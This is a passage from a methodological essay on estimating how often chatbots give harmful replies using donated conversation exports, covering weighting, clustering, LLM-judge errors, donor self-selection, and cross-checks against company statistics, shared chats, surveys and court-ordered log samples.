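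The totals used for weighting have to describe chatbot users, so a census is not enough. Sen and colleagues mention two possible sources for online platforms, usage surveys and the platforms themselves. A platform may have guessed its users' characteristics with software whose errors outsiders can't check. A survey of a random sample of the public avoids this problem, but people may misremember how often they use a chatbot. Researchers should then ask their donors the same question and weight by the answers, because weighting by the exact counts in the exports would match donors' actual usage to the usage that survey respondents remember.

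The totals must also describe the same group as the data. Sen and colleagues describe a study that reweighted a survey on approval of the US president to the demographics of Twitter users. The survey results still didn't match approval on Twitter, possibly because people who tweet about politics differ from other Twitter users. Similarly, women made up 34% of all donors in the health study but 38% of those with a health conversation. Researchers using totals for all ChatGPT users should therefore weight all 1,252 donors before selecting the health conversations.

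Weighting removes bias only if the weighting variables are related to both donation and harm, and the evidence for both relationships is weak. Hase and Haim found that demographic characteristics did not consistently distinguish donors from other respondents, and they add that such corrections rest on assumptions researchers often can't test. In the health study, age and sex were at most weakly related to harm in three of the four countries. In the fourth, Nigeria, 27.7% of women's health conversations were rated high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Together with Nigeria's overall rate of 20.6%, these figures imply that women had about 60% of the health conversations there. If their true share were 40%, weighting would lower the overall rate to about 17%. In the other three countries, weighting by age and sex would change the rates little, even if they were biased.

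Above all, weighting assumes that affected and unaffected users *within* each group are equally likely to donate. Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of young and older users, and a harm affects 2% of young users and 1% of older users, or 1.5% overall. Suppose also that young users are three times as likely to donate as older users, and that in both groups affected users are half as likely to donate as unaffected users.

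| | Young | Older | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share affected | 2.00% | 1.00% | 1.50% |
| Share of donors affected | 1.01% | 0.50% | 0.88% |
| Share after weighting by age | 1.01% | 0.50% | 0.76% |

Weighting corrects the age mix but makes the estimate worse. The surplus of young donors had offset part of the bias from affected users not donating, and the weights removed only the surplus. This example is contrived, but Sen and colleagues also warn against expecting demographic weights to solve the problem. They note that nobody has systematically studied which reweighting methods work for digital traces.

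### From labels to an interval

An invented dataset shows how these errors combine. A thousand people donate 20,000 health conversations, and the researchers want to know what share contain dangerous advice about medicines. The LLM judge flags 600. Doctors read all 600 and find that 320 contain dangerous advice. They also read one in twenty of the 19,400 conversations the judge did not flag (970 in all) and find 4 more, which suggests that it missed about 80. The estimate is therefore 400 out of 20,000, or 2.0%.

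If the conversations were independent, the standard error would be 0.10 points. With a ρ of 0.05 and a CV of 2, the design effect is 1 + (5 × 20 − 1) × 0.05, or 5.95, which raises the standard error to 0.24 points. The estimated number of missed conversations rests on only four cases, so its standard error is about 2 × 20, or 40 conversations, which is 0.20 points. The two errors combine to √(0.24² + 0.20²), or 0.31 points.

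The donation ratio requires one more number, the share *a* of donated conversations that come from affected users, meaning everyone who received dangerous advice at least once. If those users were *r* times as likely to donate as the others, and this didn't depend on how much they used the chatbot, then

corrected rate = donated rate / (*a* + *r*(1 − *a*))

Suppose *a* is 30% and *r* could be from 0.5 to 2. This range is a guess, but not an extreme one, since low well-being alone seemed to make Character.AI users about 1.3 times as likely to donate.

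| Included in the calculation | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance, with independent conversations | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| Clustering by user | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| Clustering and the judge's misses | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| Clustering, misses and the donation ratio | 0.8% to 4.0% |

The donation ratio is by far the largest source of uncertainty. The range in the last row runs from the lowest to the highest value in the intervals for all the ratios considered. It is not a 95% confidence interval, because nobody knows how probable each ratio is.

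Different improvements would narrow that last range by very different amounts:

| Improvement | Range |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 4.0% |
| Ten times as many donors | 0.9% to 3.7% |
| Doctors read ten times as many passed conversations | 0.9% to 3.8% |
| Evidence that the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25 | 1.2% to 3.0% |

Ten times as many donors would help so little partly because the doctors' reading would still limit precision. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive an interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction that behaves the same way. Once there are enough logs, only more human labels would narrow it further. Even with unlimited donors and perfect labels, uncertainty about the donation ratio would leave a range of 1.2% to 3.1%. A team with money left over should therefore spend it finding out who declined and why.

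The ratio matters even more for a very rare harm, because *a* is close to zero. If a harm is so common that almost every regular user is affected, *a* is close to 1 and the ratio has little effect. Researchers would then need to check instead whether people who received *many* harmful outputs donate at a different rate.

A careful report would state that dangerous advice appeared in 2.0% of the donated health conversations, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.6%. It would add that the rate among all the users the study could have reached was probably between 0.8% and 4.0%, assuming affected users were between half and twice as likely to donate as others.

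Sampling error **carries over** to donated conversations, which are clustered by user in the way that survey responses can be clustered by street or school. It includes the randomness in a chatbot's replies, which is part of the variation between conversations. Adjustment error **carries over with changes**, because researchers need population totals for chatbot use as well as demographics, and the provider holds the most accurate usage figures.

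## Checking the estimate against other data

Nobody knows a chatbot's true harm rate, so researchers can only check an estimate from donated conversations against other imperfect estimates. This can reveal only errors that the two sources don't share. If donated exports and a company's own logs give the same rate, the donors are probably fairly typical in this respect. But if the same LLM judge labelled both, the rates may agree because it mislabelled both in the same way.

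| Source | Removes | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Self-selection by donors | The judge's mistakes | Outsiders can't inspect the conversations |
| Publicly shared chats | Dropout during the export | The judge's mistakes | People choose which chats to publish |
| Surveys | The judge's mistakes and gaps in the files | Self-selection by participants | Forgetting and misreporting |
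| Samples obtained through a regulator or court | Self-selection by donors | The judge's mistakes | Legal limits on who may use the data |

Company logs are especially useful because they can help researchers estimate the donation ratio. Suppose the same judge labels both sources. Let *p* be the true share of users affected, *r* the donation ratio, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* the share of users it flags by mistake. For a rare harm,

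donors' rate ÷ company's rate ≈ (*rps* + *f*) / (*ps* + *f*)

Without false alarms, the ratio equals *r*. False alarms pull it towards 1 because they are equally common in both sources. For example, suppose that 0.10% of users are affected, and that the judge flags all of them but also wrongly flags another 0.10%. If affected users are three times as likely to donate, the rates will be 0.40% in the donated data and 0.20% in the other source, so the estimated ratio will be 2 instead of 3.

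### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

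The categories overlap. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also covers implicit ones.

These are signs of trouble in users, and most of the replies may have been fine. For replies in ordinary use, OpenAI gives only relative changes. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could be from 40% to 14% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI does publish absolute failure rates from tests, but it chose difficult conversations for them and warns that the rates don't represent ordinary use. The standards are also disputable, since clinicians rating replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

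The table gives a rough upper limit for one kind of harm. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, bad replies to those messages can't make up more than about 0.05% of all replies. This limit doesn't cover messages whose signs of suicidal thoughts OpenAI's software missed.

A donation study can use OpenAI's weekly figures to check whether its donors are typical, provided it also counts by week. With a weekly rate of 0.15%, the share of users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to 7.5%, if the risk were independent from week to week. Exports contain dates, so researchers can count the weeks in which each donor was active and calculate the share of those weeks with such signs. Karnam and colleagues' 300 donors had histories averaging 102 weeks, or at most about 30,600 active weeks in total. At OpenAI's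 rate, about 46 of those weeks would contain explicit signs of suicidal planning.

If the researchers found 140, it might be because distressed people are more willing to donate, or because the researchers' judge is less strict than OpenAI's. A few donors in long crises could also account for much of the difference. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and that small differences in method can change such low rates considerably. It also warns that its future figures may not be comparable with these.

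### Company studies that others can repeat

Running the same classifier on both sources would rule out differences between judges. This is possible for two company studies because the researchers published their prompts.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for emotional use by running 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. Five classifiers check for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. If one of these detects its theme, up to 20 others check for specific signs, such as the chatbot using a pet name for the user. The researchers compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with the mode's heaviest users, selected by taking the top 1,000 each day.

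The study by Phang and colleagues avoids self-selection by donors, but it covers only spoken conversations in English, which limits its use as a benchmark for text. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers found signs of emotional use 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. Donation studies that leave out voice conversations could therefore miss much of the emotional use. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they regard the results as a description of general patterns.

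In the second study, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of them. They drew the conversations at random from consumer use between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The first step also removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, which alone probably makes the final rates somewhat too low.

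Sharma and colleagues also report that more than 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a weak test on a four-level scale. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating whenever that rating was "none", "mild" or "moderate". The 0.076% figure also depends on the distinction between "moderate" and "severe", which are only one level apart.

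The study was about harm to users, so its screening step also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent. Its figures therefore can't supply the data on harm to third parties that donated exports lack.

Researchers with donated Claude exports could run the same prompts and compare the results, if the same judge model is still available. They would need a large sample. At Anthropic's rate, 50,000 conversations would contain only about 38 severe cases, and a few donors might account for most of them.

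### Comparing what people talk about

Most donation studies can't compare harm rates in this way, but they can check whether their donors use the chatbot for the same purposes as other people. Microsoft researchers made this possible for health. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, sorted more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 into 12 categories, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the same categories for their donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The ranges show the lowest and highest country:

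| Purpose | Share of Copilot health conversations | Share of donated health conversations | High-risk share among donated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% | 28.3–48.9% | 7.9–11.9% |
| Symptoms and test results | 10.9% | 15.1–17.6% | 33.4–40.3% |
| Existing conditions and their care | 8.0% | 12.1–15.7% | 39.8–47.7% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% | 1.8–17.2% | 22.7–34.3% |

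The donors asked more than Copilot users about symptoms and existing conditions, which are the riskiest categories. If we reweight the donated conversations to match Copilot's mix of purposes, the overall high-risk share falls from 22% to about 18%. This estimate uses the midpoint of each range for the high-risk shares and assumes that all other categories are equally risky.

That doesn't make 18% the better estimate for ChatGPT, because Copilot users may want different things. Academic work and medical paperwork together made up 21% of Copilot's health conversations, and both were far more common on desktop computers than on phones. Only 22% of the conversations came from the United States, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues don't report the mix for the donors' four countries.

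The two teams also applied the categories differently. To protect privacy, the Microsoft researchers worked from short summaries written by a language model. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model label individual messages, then gave each conversation the most common health label among its messages. A conversation that moves from a general question to a personal symptom could end up in different categories in the two studies.

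In the Copilot data, one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or parent. In Nigeria, 11% of the female donors' health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of the men's. In Pakistan, the figures were 9% for women and 4% for men. A sample with too many men, such as the one from Pakistan, could therefore contain too little advice about children.

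OpenAI's usage figures are a closer match for ChatGPT. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the main shares as 29% for practical guidance, 24% for seeking information and 24% for writing. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's categories to their donors' conversations, they found a similar pattern, with slightly more writing and information seeking and less technical help. Work made up 18.5% of the Indian donors' conversations, compared with 27% in OpenAI's global figures. They attribute the lower share to the many young people and students in the sample.

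A study can use OpenAI's categories and still label conversations differently from OpenAI. By the end of the period, the software labelled about a fifth of the donors' conversations as "expressing", meaning that donors were expressing themselves rather than asking for information or a task. But in a hand-labelled sample, people agreed with only 35% of the software's "expressing" labels, and the software found 78% of the conversations that people put in this category. If those rates apply to all the conversations, the true share is 0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78, or about 9%. A researcher who compared the raw share with OpenAI's could wrongly conclude that the donors were unusual when the difference came from labelling errors.

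The figures on health are harder to reconcile. EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* reports OpenAI data that put health at more than 5% of messages, which looks compatible with 7.7% of donated conversations. The share of users who ask about health is harder to match. If a quarter of regular users ask every week, nearly all of them should ask eventually, unless mostly the same people ask each week. Only 60% of the donors had any health conversation, although at least 530 of the 1,252 had histories of a year or more. The donors may ask about health less often than other users, OpenAI may define health more broadly, or the researchers may have missed medical questions in chats about other subjects.

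The reference figures should cover the same period as the donations. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, work with images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. That release came too late to affect the four-country exports. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides usage data that anyone may download and reuse, so researchers can compare their donors with it without asking OpenAI for help.

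### Why the same topics can hide different harm rates

The overall harm rate is the average of the topics' harm rates, weighted by each topic's share of conversations. If the donated conversations have the same topic mix as another dataset, this confirms the shares but not the harm rates within topics.

Suppose users have 100,000 conversations, 5,000 of them about mental health, and 100 of those 5,000 contain a harmful reply. If users delete half of the 100 before donating, the share about mental health falls from 5.00% to 4.95%. That change is too small for researchers to notice, but the harm rate has halved from 0.10% to 0.05%. The rarer the harm, the less deleting these conversations changes the topic mix.

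A mismatch is more informative, but only if harm varies between topics, as it often does. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of Claude's conversations, while programming makes up only 4.2% of ChatGPT's messages, according to United Nations University. So Claude's overall rate would be lower even if the two chatbots were equally safe on every topic.

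### Conversations that people publish

Some users publish conversations through a link. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (*SHARECHAT*, 2025) searched the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for such links and collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 were with ChatGPT, 17,305 with Perplexity, 14,415 with Grok, 7,402 with Gemini and 946 with Claude.

The collection is useful for comparing products. For example, it preserves whole Gemini conversations, which researchers may have to piece together from Gemini's own export. Yan and colleagues also argue that, as with donated exports, users behaved naturally because they decided to share their conversations only after having them.

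But sharing afterwards creates a different selection problem. A conversation is included only if someone creates a link and the archive finds it. Most people wouldn't publish a conversation about their own suicidal thoughts, but they might post one in which a chatbot recommends eating stones because it is entertaining. Users may also share harmful conversations because they like them. In feedback that Claude users sent to Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The harm rate among published conversations could therefore be too low or too high.

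OpenAI's moderation software flagged 3.2% of chatbot messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 5.18% in WildChat. This difference doesn't show that the shared conversations were safer for their users. The products and periods differ, and people may avoid publishing toxic conversations. Toxicity also means things like insults and sexual content, so a polite reply that gave a fatal dosage wouldn't count. The measured toxicity rate also depends on the software. Another program, Detoxify, flagged only 1.6% of ShareChat's chatbot messages, although it analysed fewer languages.

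Public chats are better for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how often each kind occurs. If researchers see a dangerous pattern in ShareChat that their judge never flags in donated exports, they should check whether the judge can detect it.

### Asking the same people

Surveys can cover users who would never donate an export. But they reintroduce response error, because people may forget or hide a harmful reply, and they can't report one they didn't recognise as harmful.

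If donors also answer a survey, any disagreement between the survey and their logs must come from their answers, the files or the labels. When a different group answers the survey, the disagreement may also arise simply because the groups differ, as in Sehgal and colleagues' comparison of donors with other Prolific workers.

Karnam and colleagues asked their donors what they mainly used ChatGPT for, and 71% named learning and education. The share of conversations that were educational may differ, because a user can regard something as a main purpose even if it takes up only a tenth of their conversations. A survey should therefore ask about something researchers can count in the logs, such as whether the person asked about a medicine in the past month.

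Phang and colleagues also linked survey answers to logs within OpenAI. The 4,076 respondents included 1,743 heavy users of voice mode and 2,333 people from the random group. The two groups' answers differed only slightly, even on whether they considered ChatGPT a friend, but the classifiers generally found more emotional signs in heavy users' conversations. Perhaps heavy users don't notice how emotional their use has become, or the classifiers overestimate it. The survey also has a selection problem, because it was an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

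For harm, the most useful cases are those where the two sources disagree. Suppose 300 donors say whether ChatGPT gave them health advice in the past year that they later learned was wrong:

| | Judge found unsafe advice | Judge found none |
|---|---|---|
| Donor reports bad advice | 25 | 15 |
| Donor reports none | 80 | 180 |

The 80 donors flagged only by the judge may not have noticed the problem, or the judge may have flagged them wrongly. A doctor could read their conversations to check. Another 15 donors reported a problem that the judge did not flag, and the researchers should ask them what happened. The judge may have missed the conversation, the donor may have deleted it, or the advice may have come from another chatbot. Each explanation involves a different error, and comparing only the two totals (40 and 105) would not distinguish them.

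### Random samples through regulators and courts

A random sample of a provider's logs would let an independent researcher avoid both donor self-selection and the provider's control over what gets published. There are two legal routes to such a sample, but neither is a general solution yet.

The first, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

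The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, for which the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, but the Commission must designate the service before researchers can use the right to request its logs. If the designation covered only search, researchers might get conversations in which ChatGPT looked something up on the web but not those in which a user confided in it.

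The second route is a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, drawn at random from consumer use between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were unrelated to the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

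Such a sample would be far better for measuring rare harms than any existing set of donations. A harmful output that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 200 times. But the publishers' lawyers and experts received access for the lawsuit under a confidentiality order and can't share the conversations with health researchers. The sample also predates GPT-5 and lacks chats that OpenAI had already erased. Since it consists of separate conversations, a rater couldn't consider what a user had revealed in earlier ones.

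The case is still a useful precedent because it shows that a company can draw and de-identify a very large random sample when a court requires it. A regulator could ask for a similar sample better suited to measuring harm, such as the complete histories of 50,000 randomly chosen users, which researchers could read only on a secure server.

### What donated exports still add

Donors know about the study and agree to it, whereas the people who had the 20 million conversations had no say in whether lawyers could read them. Consent also lets researchers go back and ask donors whether they followed the advice, whether a doctor later corrected it, or why a month is missing from the file. Company researchers can also link surveys to logs, as Phang and colleagues did, but outsiders can't repeat that work.

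Donors can also provide their full histories. Sharma and colleagues had to judge each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions, even though they worked with Anthropic's own data. As a result, they couldn't tell whether a user who seemed stable in one conversation had described a breakdown the week before.

Donated exports also let researchers investigate questions that a provider might prefer not to answer. OpenAI published how much its replies had improved, but not how many were still bad. A team with donated exports can estimate that number, even if imprecisely, and another team can challenge the estimate if the donors let the first team share their conversations.

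Survey researchers often check their results against a census or official records. Researchers studying donated chatbot conversations can adapt this practice, but the companies under study own the best reference data. Response error doesn't apply to the chatbot's replies, which are already in the log, but it does apply to any survey that researchers use as a check.
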